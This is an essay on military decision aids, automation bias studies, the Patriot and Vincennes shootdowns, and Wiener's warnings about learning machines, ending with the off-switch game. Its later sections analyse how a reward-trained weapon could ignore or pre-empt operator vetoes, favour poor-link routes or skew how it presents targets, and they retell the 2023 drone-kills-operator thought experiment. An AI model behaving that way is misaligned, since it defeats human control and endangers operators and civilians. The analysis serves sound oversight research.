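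The Joint Universal Lesson Learned System was an archive of 908 lessons, each with 43 fields, of which users could search 28. The search engine did not match synonyms or different forms of the same word, so a planner who searched for "airport" could miss a lesson about an "airfield". Planners also had to know that the archive existed, find time to use it, learn its software and interpret what they found. Weber and colleagues thought it generally unrealistic to expect all this of people preparing an operation.

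One proposed system would monitor a plan as it develops and alert the planner when a stored lesson applies. In one example, a planner is organizing the evacuation of civilians from a country in crisis. The planner chooses a commercial airport as a staging base and adds the task of coordinating with its air traffic controllers. The program finds a lesson from an earlier operation, in which military flights overloaded the civilian controllers. It then recommends assigning military controllers to the operation and transporting them to the airport. The planner can accept one or both recommendations, or ignore them.

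This alert addresses some of the objections to a bare precedent. It arrives while the planner can still change the plan, and it includes a reason the planner can check. For example, if the airport already handles more flights than the evacuation will add, the lesson doesn't apply.

Weber and colleagues did not report a test with planners. The main risk is probably too many alerts. An evacuation plan can have hundreds of subtasks, and if each one brings up a few loosely related lessons, planners may start to dismiss them unread. Stricter matching would produce fewer alerts but miss more useful lessons. The right setting depends on how busy the planners are and how much damage a missed lesson could do, so the developers would have to find it by watching people use the system.

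### The Air Force's DASH trials

Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested newer software for a similar purpose in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first, a two-week event in Las Vegas in April 2025. Military operators and developers from industry and the Air Force worked together there and built microservices, small programs that each do one job within a larger system, to speed up and improve decisions in a fast-moving battle.

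The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System team led the second experiment that summer, together with a training squadron, a planning command and the research laboratory's human performance wing, according to Henley (2025) in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. The third took place in September, and Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that Canada and the United Kingdom took part.

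The Air Force says the software makes battle management faster and more accurate, but it ran the trials and announced the results itself, so they are weaker evidence than an independent test would be. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives a more mixed account. A hallucination is a plausible output with no basis in fact. In a tactical plan, it might be a tanker aircraft that doesn't exist or a missile with more range than the real one. Such a mistake is hard to catch because the rest of the plan may be correct.

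The usual measures of this software are how fast it produces courses of action, how many it produces and what share of them would work. None is sufficient alone. Suppose a staff takes 20 minutes to write three plans, two of which would work, and a program writes 30 plans in ten seconds, half of which would work. The program has produced more than seven times as many workable plans, but if an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, checking all 30 takes an hour. If the officer picks one of the program's plans without checking, it has a 50 per cent chance of working, compared with 67 per cent for one of the staff's plans.

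A ranked list reduces this work only if the ranking is good. A better measure of the whole system would be how long the officer and the program together take to reach a plan, and how often that plan works. The people who judge the plans should not know which came from the machine, since knowing could bias them for or against those plans.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team, said the next experiment would generate courses of action that help reveal "risk, opportunity gain/loss, material gain/loss", according to The War Zone. Showing these separately for each plan is more useful than combining them into one score. An officer who must save aircraft for tomorrow can then choose a plan with a lower chance of success but smaller expected losses, without having to work out how the program weighed the two.

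### What the numbers on the screen mean

Tactical aids display several kinds of number, many of which lie between 0 and 1 or can easily be shown as percentages. A hurried officer could easily mistake a similarity score or a utility score for a chance of success. The simplest precaution is to label each number in words and use percentages only for probabilities.

If a confidence figure is labelled as a probability, developers also need to test whether it is accurate. If a program gives 200 recommendations a confidence of 80 per cent, about 160 of them should succeed. A program that passes this test at every level of confidence is well calibrated. Developers can check this in simulation, but the result applies only to simulated fights. In war, commanders will follow some recommendations and reject others, and nobody learns how the rejected ones would have turned out.

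The number of battles behind a percentage also matters. Suppose the attacker won three of the four most similar battles in a library. A program could display this as 75 per cent, the same figure as for 30 wins out of 40. If the battles were a random sample of comparable ones, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 30 to 95 per cent in the first case and from about 60 to 86 per cent in the second. Recorded battles are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger in both cases. "Three of four" is easier to understand than an interval, and it shows the officer that one different result would have changed the figure by 25 percentage points.

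### What a sound display shows

The officer needs to see what data the advice comes from, including how many engagements there were, when they took place, and whether they were real or simulated. If the program learned from people's choices, the display should name those people, especially if the operator is one of them. In the invented attack, the officer should see that the library contains only three battles, which is a reason to give the advice very little weight.

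The display should also show how far the present case is from that data. A search always returns a closest match, even when nothing in the library is close. The program can compare the match's score with the scores that are normal for the library. If most stored battles have a neighbour that scores above 0.9, a best match of 0.76 means the present situation is unusual. The program should also list the largest differences by name, because an officer can judge the importance of "defenders dug in now, but not in the stored battle" much better than that of a 0.24 shortfall in the score. It should also point out anything important that the records lack, such as drones.

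The screen that shows the recommendation should also show alternatives, with the reasons for and against each. Two or three different kinds of plan are more useful than ten variations on a frontal attack. If two options are nearly tied, the display should mark them as such, because listing one first would otherwise suggest a preference that the data can't support.

Finally, the officer should be able to see what would change the advice. The program can find this out by changing one fact at a time and repeating the calculation. In the invented attack, the scouts reported a prepared position. If it is really fortified, Battle A still scores 0.76 but Battle B rises to 0.80, so the closest precedent changes from a victory to a defeat. An officer who sees this before giving the order can send the scouts back to check how strong the defences are.

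## Do operators overrule the machine when it is wrong?

An officer who sees that a recommendation depends on a doubtful scouting report still has to reject it. In experiments, people often fail to reject wrong advice even when they have better evidence in front of them. They followed it about 8 per cent of the time in one of the main studies and about 65 per cent in another. The tasks and the people differed so much that no single figure would apply to every command post.

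### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It causes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by firing at a decoy the software has labelled a tank. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, such as a real tank the software failed to detect. An operator veto can prevent only errors of commission, because the operator has nothing to reject when the machine flags nothing.

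The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's sound advice in favour of one's own worse judgement. Frequent vetoes therefore do not in themselves show good supervision. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them sound. An operator who rejects eight of the ten bad ones and 20 of the good ones makes 22 mistakes, while an operator who accepts everything makes ten. The first operator may still do less harm if accepting a bad recommendation would kill friendly troops and rejecting a good one would only cause a delay.

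### Students with a faulty assistant

*Automation*, Skitka's 1990s report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simulated flying task. Each student used a joystick to keep a target centred, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right.

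Each student dealt with 100 events. The aid missed six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. The students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, although they could have caught each error by checking the gauges or the map. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

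Even so, the aid improved the overall score by five events. Students gave about 0.13 more correct responses per event when it worked and about 0.52 fewer when it failed. At those rates, it would stop improving the score once it failed on about one event in five. This assumes that people would not become more careful with a worse aid. It also counts every event equally, although in combat one attack on the wrong target could outweigh many routine gains.

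On average, the students guessed that about 82 per cent of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94 per cent. But doubting the aid in general did not help busy students spot the instructions that were wrong.

Trained pilots make these errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" indications they had expected but that had not appeared. An inquiry that relies on operators' memories may therefore overestimate how much they checked.

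### Choosing a missile against the clock

In the early 2000s, the US Navy was developing a Tomahawk cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight. If a new target appeared, the operator would have to choose quickly among the missiles already in the air. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer should recommend a missile.

Sixty-four engineering students trained for about an hour and a half, then received a paper table of missiles and targets. Each student solved one problem with the table alone and one in which shaded circles ranked the three possible missiles. For half the students, the top-ranked missile was the wrong choice because of an intelligence report that the ranking program could not take into account.

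The students decided significantly faster with the ranking, whether or not it was right. They were significantly less accurate when it was wrong than when it was right, but some of this difference may be because the students with the wrong ranking also had an extra report to consider, which made their problem harder. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a ranking speeds up decisions than of how many mistakes the ranking caused.

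Cummings and Guerlain removed the ranking from their next prototype. The computer would still list the missiles that could reach the target, because checking up to 128 of them by hand would overwhelm an operator, but the operator would choose without a recommendation. This prevents a bad ranking from influencing the choice, but the operator could still miss a suitable missile if the program left it off the list.

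### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a suggestion, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the suggestion was right.

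The estimated rate of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Half of the suggestions were right, so these figures measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

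A group of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test in May 2025. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the cadets switched to it about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

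Kahn and colleagues also give lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, but these are shares of all easy rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right.

The cadets therefore resisted wrong advice better, contrary to the older worry that soldiers might be especially likely to obey a machine. Their training may be the reason, but they were also much better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the civilians. The civilians were barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. They had also taken the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The adjustments allow for some of these differences, but a comparison of two existing groups can't isolate the effect of training.

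The paper's figures for algorithm aversion are less convincing. It reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and concludes that people distrust good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The civila count is 718 rejections in 1,592 rounds. Since the advice was right in only about half of those rounds, the civilians would have had to reject correct advice nine times in ten. The count apparently includes people who had no reason to change their answer because it was already right. If so, the real rate of distrust must be lower, but it can't be calculated from the published totals.

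Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population. It tested responses to a one-word label from an unnamed algorithm. Language models give advice in fluent sentences, with reasons that may be false, and no published experiment seems to have measured how often soldiers follow such advice when it is wrong. The cadets' 8 per cent should not be assumed to apply to language models, because a plausible reason may be harder to dismiss than a bare label.

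### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. Patriot is an air-defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar tracks. Its crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles in that war, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

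The first aircraft hit was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait before dawn on 23 March, local time. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* records that a Patriot missile destroyed it after the battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. Presenting the inquiry's findings to Parliament, junior defence minister Caplin (2004) said the battery had been following its rules of engagement for self-defence and that no single cause was to blame.

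One cause was the Tornado's transponder, which should have answered an electronic "friend or foe" query. According to FlightGlobal (2004), it had probably lost power, although it seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working. The inquiry also criticised Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the training. FlightGlobal says the battery was in "autonomous mode" and links this to its communications equipment, so the phrase seems to mean that the battery was cut off from other units, not that the computer fired by itself. US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report.

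Two days later a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, and about a week after that another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a Navy F/A-18, according to SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work*.

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance and found three main weaknesses. The friend-or-foe equipment worked very poorly, as exercises had already shown. Batteries received little information from other radars and could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedure was also largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. That procedure would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

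A system can be right nearly all the time and still be dangerous when real targets are rare. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, one for every 20,500 sorties, but there were so few real targets that these two made up nearly a fifth of its eleven engagements. An operator who learns only that the software almost never misidentifies an aircraft will greatly overestimate the chance that an object it labels a missile really is one.

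The Tornado case is better evidence that an organisation can leave its operators unable to overrule a machine than that individual operators have automation bias. Skitka's students had an accurate gauge next to each wrong instruction, whereas the Patriot crew had no transponder reply, poor links to other units and a classification that meant they were under attack. To overrule the machine, they would have needed information they mostly lacked, or rules that told them to hold fire when in doubt. Hawley, who had worked with Patriot for over 35 years, similarly stressed in a 2017 paper for the think tank CNAS how hard it is to prepare people for the tasks that automation leaves to them.

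Patriot did not learn its classifications from battle data, so we cannot tell from the shootdowns whether people would supervise a system that learns tactics better or worse. But Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks, and the Army used it in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Operators would face the same problem with a learning system trained on one kind of war and used in another. The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more oversight and control, which meant changing the software, displays and training together.

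### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down an airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Officials acknowledged that the crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter and were under severe stress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

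When the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the machine's data were largely correct. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner as it flew slowly and climbed in a civilian air corridor. The crew misread the data and concluded that the plane was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' report on the Navy's investigation, *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a memorandum approving the findings and directing the regional commander to withdraw an administrative censure.

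Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion. They say Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. But Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that even if a crewman had not reported a military identification signal, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. So although the crew had correct measurements of height and speed, Aegis had apparently not identified the aircraft as an airliner.

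Crowe added that the false report that the airliner was descending reached the captain only 20 to 30 seconds before he fired, when he already had permission. That report can't explain why he asked for permission, although it may have removed his last reason to wait. The label "assumed hostile" probably mattered more, because it meant that missing information counted against the airliner. Crowe said that the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft was not joining the fight.

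The disaster therefore shows that people cannot always be relied on to correct machines, because a stressed crew can draw a wrong conclusion from good data. A system that stated in plain words that the aircraft was climbing might have helped. However, Aegis did not recommend a tactic it had learned, so the case does not show how often people reject good tactical advice.

### How much can one person check?

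Even a careful operator with good information needs time. Suppose a program proposes a target every 10 seconds and a proper check takes 30. The largest share of proposals that the operators can check is

share checked = number of operators × (seconds between proposals / seconds per check)

up to a maximum of 1. For one operator this is 10/30, or a third. In an hour the program makes 360 proposals, and the operator can check 120 of them by working without a break.

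Now suppose that 5 per cent of the proposals (18 an hour) are wrong, and that a proper check always finds the mistake. The table compares some ways of organising the work.

| Arrangement | Wrong proposals checked per hour | Wrong proposals not checked |
|---|---|---|
| One operator, proposals picked at random | 6 | 12 |
| Two operators who divide the proposals | 12 | 6 |
| Two operators who check the same proposals | 6 | 12 |
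| One operator, and a filter that sends on 120 proposals, including 90% of the wrong ones | 16.2 | 1.8 |
| One operator, one proposal every 30 seconds | 6 | 0 |

A second operator helps only if the two divide the work, and it takes three to review every proposal. Even three would fall behind when proposals arrived in bursts.

The filter looks like the best trade-off, but the 90 per cent figure is an assumption. If the filter learned from the same data as the program, a decoy that fools one will probably fool the other. A filter that did no better than chance at picking proposals would leave 12 wrong ones unchecked, as before.

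Operators can check every proposal if the program slows to 120 an hour, but the force then loses two thirds of the speed it bought the program for.

The operator could also look at all 360 proposals for 10 seconds each. This would catch more mistakes than checking a third of the proposals properly if a hurried look finds more than one mistake in three. A hurried look might not find that many if the evidence that exposes a decoy takes 20 seconds to open.

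What happens to the unchecked proposals matters even more. Cummings and Guerlain use a ten-level scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts only if a person approves, while at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. With one operator and a proposal every 10 seconds, 240 proposals an hour would go unchecked. They would wait at level 5 but go ahead at level 6. An organisation can describe both levels as human control, even though at level 6 the computer acts when the operator is too busy to respond.

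### Which remedies work?

Training has the best evidence, but its effect is modest. In a further experiment, Skitka gave 144 students one of three kinds of instruction. Students told only that they could check the aid followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions. Those told they must check it followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Students who were also taught about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59, a third fewer than the first group but still more than two in five of the wrong instructions. None of the training reduced the number of events students missed when the aid did not announce them.

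Teaching operators about AI in general may be less useful than teaching them about this specific mistake. In the nine-country experiment, people with a moderate background in AI relied on it more than those with very little. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to test whether a short course makes operators more careful before assuming that it does.

Two common safeguards, adding the word "Verify" to each instruction and adding a second crew member, did not measurably reduce errors in the same experiment. The second person also had arithmetic problems to solve, so a partner whose only job was checking might have done better. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots answerable for their performance did not significantly help. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but perhaps careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

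The evidence for showing operators the machine's error rate is weaker than one might expect. Skitka's students already believed that the aid was less reliable than it was, and they followed it anyway. The West Point cadets did respond to what they heard about the adviser, switching nearly twice as often when told it was extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. But both versions were equally accurate, so the cadets were trusting a description that had no bearing on the advice in front of them. To be useful, an error rate would have to be accurate for the conditions at hand. For a Patriot crew, the useful figure would have been how often an object that the software classified as a missile turned out to be a friendly aircraft.

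Asking operators for their own judgement before they see the advice is sensible, but these experiments did not test it, because everyone in the aircraft studies answered first and no comparison group saw the advice first. The low error rates in those studies are encouraging, but Skitka's students were doing several tasks at once, which could explain their higher error rate just as well. The method also takes time. If it lengthened a check from 30 seconds to 40, one operator could check only a quarter of the proposals.

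All these researchers measured automation bias by planting false recommendations, but none tested whether doing so regularly keeps operators alert. It might, since a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Even if it doesn't, commanders could use planted recommendations to measure how often an operator follows wrong advice. Estimating that rate to within five percentage points, when the true rate is about 10 per cent, takes roughly 140 planted recommendations. If one proposal in 40 is planted and the operator checks 120 an hour, that is about 46 hours of work. Most of this testing should take place in exercises, because a false recommendation that an operator approves during a real operation could lead to a real attack unless a separate safeguard stops it.

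## Could the system itself override a command?

An operator who spots every wrong recommendation still relies on the machine to stop when told to. Norbert Wiener doubted that a learning machine would always obey, or that the order would always come in time. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) traces cybernetics, the study of control and communication that Wiener founded, to his wartime work predicting aircraft paths for anti-aircraft guns.

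### A victory on points

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) used Arthur Samuel's checkers program as his main evidence. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the program could beat Samuel. Wiener concluded that such machines escape "the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

He accepted that people might eventually be able to understand anything a machine did, but he worried that they would understand it too late. A machine that works much faster than its operators may finish its task before they understand how it is doing it, and their criticism is then useless.

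Even with a working stop button, an operator may lack the information that would show when to press it. Wiener compared this operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who falls over because he cannot feel the position of his limbs. Wiener also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

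Wiener thought it quite possible that learning machines would decide when to launch a nuclear attack. They would have to train on war games, because fighting enough nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change too quickly anyway. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" and destroyed the country.

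Suppose a naval game awards ten points for each enemy ship sunk and doesn't count the player's own losses. Plan A sinks six ships and loses one, for 60 points. Plan B sinks seven and loses nine, for 70 points, so a system trained to maximize points would choose Plan B. If the designers deduct five points for each ship lost, Plan A scores 55 and Plan B scores 25. The score now accounts for lost ships, but it still misses anything else the designers left out, such as a neutral ferry in the line of fire.

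Wiener developed this point a few years later in *God and Golem, Inc.*, where he compared learning machines to the magic in stories, which grants exactly what people ask for. In "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. A machine that plays a war game will likewise pursue victory even if its own side is exterminated, unless the definition of victory includes that side's survival. Such a definition was hard to check, because war games always lag behind real war and no one had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons.

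To reduce the risk of disaster, Wiener wanted a person to be able to intervene along the way, since people usually get what they want by checking their progress and turning back if necessary. He would not have liked to ride in the first automatic car without "a handle by which I could take over control". John Glenn had that option in his spacecraft and, according to Hong, insisted on taking manual control when its automatic system began to malfunction.

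Wiener was less impressed by failsafe devices, which make a machine fail in a harmless way. He thought them useful against a danger that engineers understood, but of little value against one that nobody had recognised. He also suspected that some officials would welcome a machine they could not fully understand, because they could blame it for a terrible decision. Asked by a magazine whether computers might get the upper hand, he replied that the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness", according to U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*

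### Samuel's refutation

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960, writing that "a machine is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, it outputs nothing that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied. The press covered the exchange, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a 1960 newspaper page on which IBM's experts assure readers that "electronic brains" are no threat.

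Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), he described Wiener's later concern as an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears as "largely unjustified". In another draft, he added that the latest advances in computers would have worried Wiener even more.

Samuel was right that a machine needs no will of its own to act, and this weakens some of Wiener's arguments. Wiener compared machines to slaves and claimed that complete intelligence and complete subservience cannot go together. But a program can become very good at evading missiles without acquiring any tendency to disobey. The checkers example is also weak. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* judges that the program never matched the claims made for it, and Wiener himself reported that Samuel, who was no expert, could beat it again after some practice. More importantly, losing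 a game to a program doesn't mean losing control of it, since Samuel could have switched the computer off in the middle of a game it was winning.

Wiener's warning about nuclear weapons also went beyond his evidence. He wrote that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States or Russia was considering using learning machines to decide whether to launch them, but a lack of contrary evidence does not show that either was.

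However, Samuel's argument does not refute Wiener's main point. Even if everything a machine does follows from what people put in, they may not foresee what will follow. The Navy's learning program SAMUEL found a timed turn that worked only because every simulated missile started at the same speed. It derived the turn from the rules and simulator its designers gave it, as Samuel said a machine must, but they had not intended it. Wiener's war game would go wrong in the same way, without any malfunction.

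The argument about speed still holds too. It applies to any machine that can do irreversible damage before a person understands what is happening, even one that doesn't learn and isn't intelligent. Samuel's later claim that events had proved Wiener wrong is weak evidence against either point. The computers of those two decades mostly did other work, so their general benefits are little evidence of what a learning machine would do in command of weapons.

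A machine could act against a command, or without waiting for one, for three main reasons. People may have given it authority in advance, it may have lost contact with them, or it may have learned that disobeying earns a higher payoff. Only the last resembles disobedience, and the three cases have different remedies.

### Authority given in advance

A machine with delegated authority acts unless someone stops it in time. Suppose a defensive weapon announces a target and fires ten seconds later. The announcement takes one second to reach the operator, who needs seven seconds to recognise a mistake. The order to cancel takes three seconds to reach the weapon, so it arrives one second after the weapon has fired. The veto has no effect, even though the operator made the right decision and the machine followed its instructions.

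The people who set the ten-second window decided how much control the operator has. They could lengthen it to 15 seconds, unless the incoming missile would arrive first. In that case, they have to decide beforehand where and when the weapon may fire on its own, because nobody will be able to decide during the engagement.

Letting a system take control can also save the operator's life. The US Air Force introduced the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on the F-16 in 2014. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and Auto GCAS pulled his F-16 out of its dive while his instructor was still telling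 him to recover.

The system overrides the pilot by design, and several features make this acceptable. Its purpose is easy to state, because almost no pilot wants to fly into the ground. It waits until the pilot has almost no time left to act, performs one brief manoeuvre, and lets a conscious pilot override it. Its developers ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. An unnecessary pull-up may spoil an attack or endanger a nearby aircraft, but the pilot can usually resume the flight. If a weapon fires unnecessarily, the shot can't be undone, and it is much harder to write a rule for whether to attack a particular target than for whether an aircraft is about to crash.

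### A lost link

A machine may also act against a command that it never received. Suppose an unmanned aircraft sets out to attack a bridge and loses radio contact after ten minutes. Two minutes later, its commanders learn that refugees are crossing and cancel the attack. The aircraft's next move depends on the standing order people gave it for lost contact, which might be to carry on, circle until contact returns, or fly home.

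Carrying on and flying home both have drawbacks. Suppose a force flies 200 missions, loses contact on 20 of them, and would have cancelled one of those 20 attacks. If the aircraft carry on, they will make one unwanted attack. If they fly home, the force will lose 19 attacks it wanted. An enemy that notices that jamming sends the aircraft home has a reason to jam all of them, which could make that loss much larger. But if the aircraft carry on, commanders can't correct a mistake they discover after losing contact.

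A standing order can lie between these extremes. Commanders might let the aircraft attack only if someone has confirmed the target within the last five minutes, or they might let it observe but not fire while it is out of contact. These rules limit the harm an outdated order can do without requiring the machine to judge whether its commanders would have changed their minds.

The lost link is more dangerous if the machine also learns from a reward that depends on completed attacks. If it completes more attacks when out of contact, training may favour routes behind hills, where the radio works badly. The designers may see only that the machine has learned to use sheltered routes, which are good tactics for other reasons.

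### When obedience costs points

A learning system that is rewarded for each engagement can earn less by obeying its operator. Suppose a program earns ten points per engagement and proposes 100 engagements, of which the operator vetoes 30. The program earns 700 points if it obeys the vetoes and 1,000 if it ignores them.

The designers can deduct a penalty of *p* points each time the program ignores a veto. Obeying then pays better if

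700 > 1,000 − 30*p*

so *p* must be greater than 10. If the scoring detects only half of the violations, the penalty must exceed 20. The table shows what happens with two different penalties when the scoring catches every violation.

| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys all 30 vetoes | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Ignores all 30 vetoes | 1,000 | 850 | 550 |
| Engages before the 30 vetoes can arrive | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

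The larger penalty makes ignoring a veto a bad choice. But it applies only to engagements after a veto, so a program can avoid it by acting before the veto comes. It would also avoid the penalty if it learned to work where the link was poor, or to present doubtful targets in a way that made the operator less likely to object. The designers could penalise each of these as well, but only after thinking of it or seeing it happen. Wiener made the same complaint about failsafe devices.

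Designers can instead stop counting vetoed engagements as losses. If they judge the program by its average score per completed engagement, it gets 700/70 = 10 when it obeys and 1,000/100 = 10 when it does not. Ignoring vetoes then gains it nothing, and a small penalty for doing so is enough to make obeying score higher.

But this scoring creates a different incentive. Suppose that 30 of the 100 engagements are difficult and score only four points each, while the other 70 score ten. Carrying out all 100 gives an average of 8.2, but if the operator vetoes the difficult ones, the average rises to 10. The program could therefore improve its score by making hard but necessary engagements look like mistakes.

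The designers could instead credit each vetoed engagement with the points it would have earned, but they would have to estimate those points correctly. If an engagement is worth five points on average and a veto brings a credit of ten, the program scores highest by proposing targets that the operator will reject. Even with a perfect estimate, the program would score the same on average whether or not it was vetoed. It would have no incentive to evade vetoes, but also none to keep the veto channel working or to alert anyone when it failed.

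None of this requires the program to understand what a veto is, because training favours whatever earned more points. But the program can learn to ignore vetoes only if ignoring them is possible and it happens to try it. If the operator's approval physically connects the power to the weapon, the program can't fire without it, however many points firing would earn, although it may still learn to influence the operator. A program like the battlefield advisor only displays past battles, so it receives no orders that it could disobey.

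### The drone story of 2023

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story of this kind at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He said that in a simulated test, a drone earned points for destroying air-defence missiles, but its operator sometimes told it not to attack. In his account, the drone killed the operator because these orders kept it from earning points. When the trainers penalised it for this, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send orders.

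News outlets around the world reported this as a real simulation, but the Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had "mis-spoken" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

The story is therefore no evidence that a military drone has attacked its operator, even in simulation. It still illustrates the arithmetic above, since a penalty for killing the operator doesn't cover destroying the tower. But a learner could discover either attack only if the simulation included the operator and the tower as things the drone could hit, and modeled how losing them affected the drone's orders. SAMUEL's simulator contained only a plane and a missile, so its plans could not have included an attack on an operator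 or a tower.

According to the society's account of the talk, Hamilton had also helped develop Auto GCAS, a real system designed to keep pilots alive by overriding them, and recalled that pilots had resisted it because it took over the aircraft.

### The off-switch game

Besides penalizing disobedience, designers can try to build a machine whose own objective gives it a reason to let people stop it. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, traces a line of work back to Wiener's warning about the purpose put into a machine, and includes in it research on this problem by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues set out their approach in *The Off-Switch Game*, first published in 2016.

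In the game, a machine can take an action at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether it may go ahead. The machine aims to do what is good for the person but is uncertain whether the action is good. The person knows more about this, so the machine can learn from their decision.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Doing nothing is worth 0.

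| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) | 1 |
| Switch off | | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 | 7 |
| Defer to a judge who errs a fifth of the time | 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.2 × (−20) | 4.4 |
| Defer to the same judge when waiting costs 5 | 4.4 − 5 | −0.6 |

A perfect judge allows the action only when it is good, so the machine keeps all of the gain and avoids all of the loss. In general, if *U* is the action's value to the person and E stands for an average over the machine's uncertainty, then

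E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

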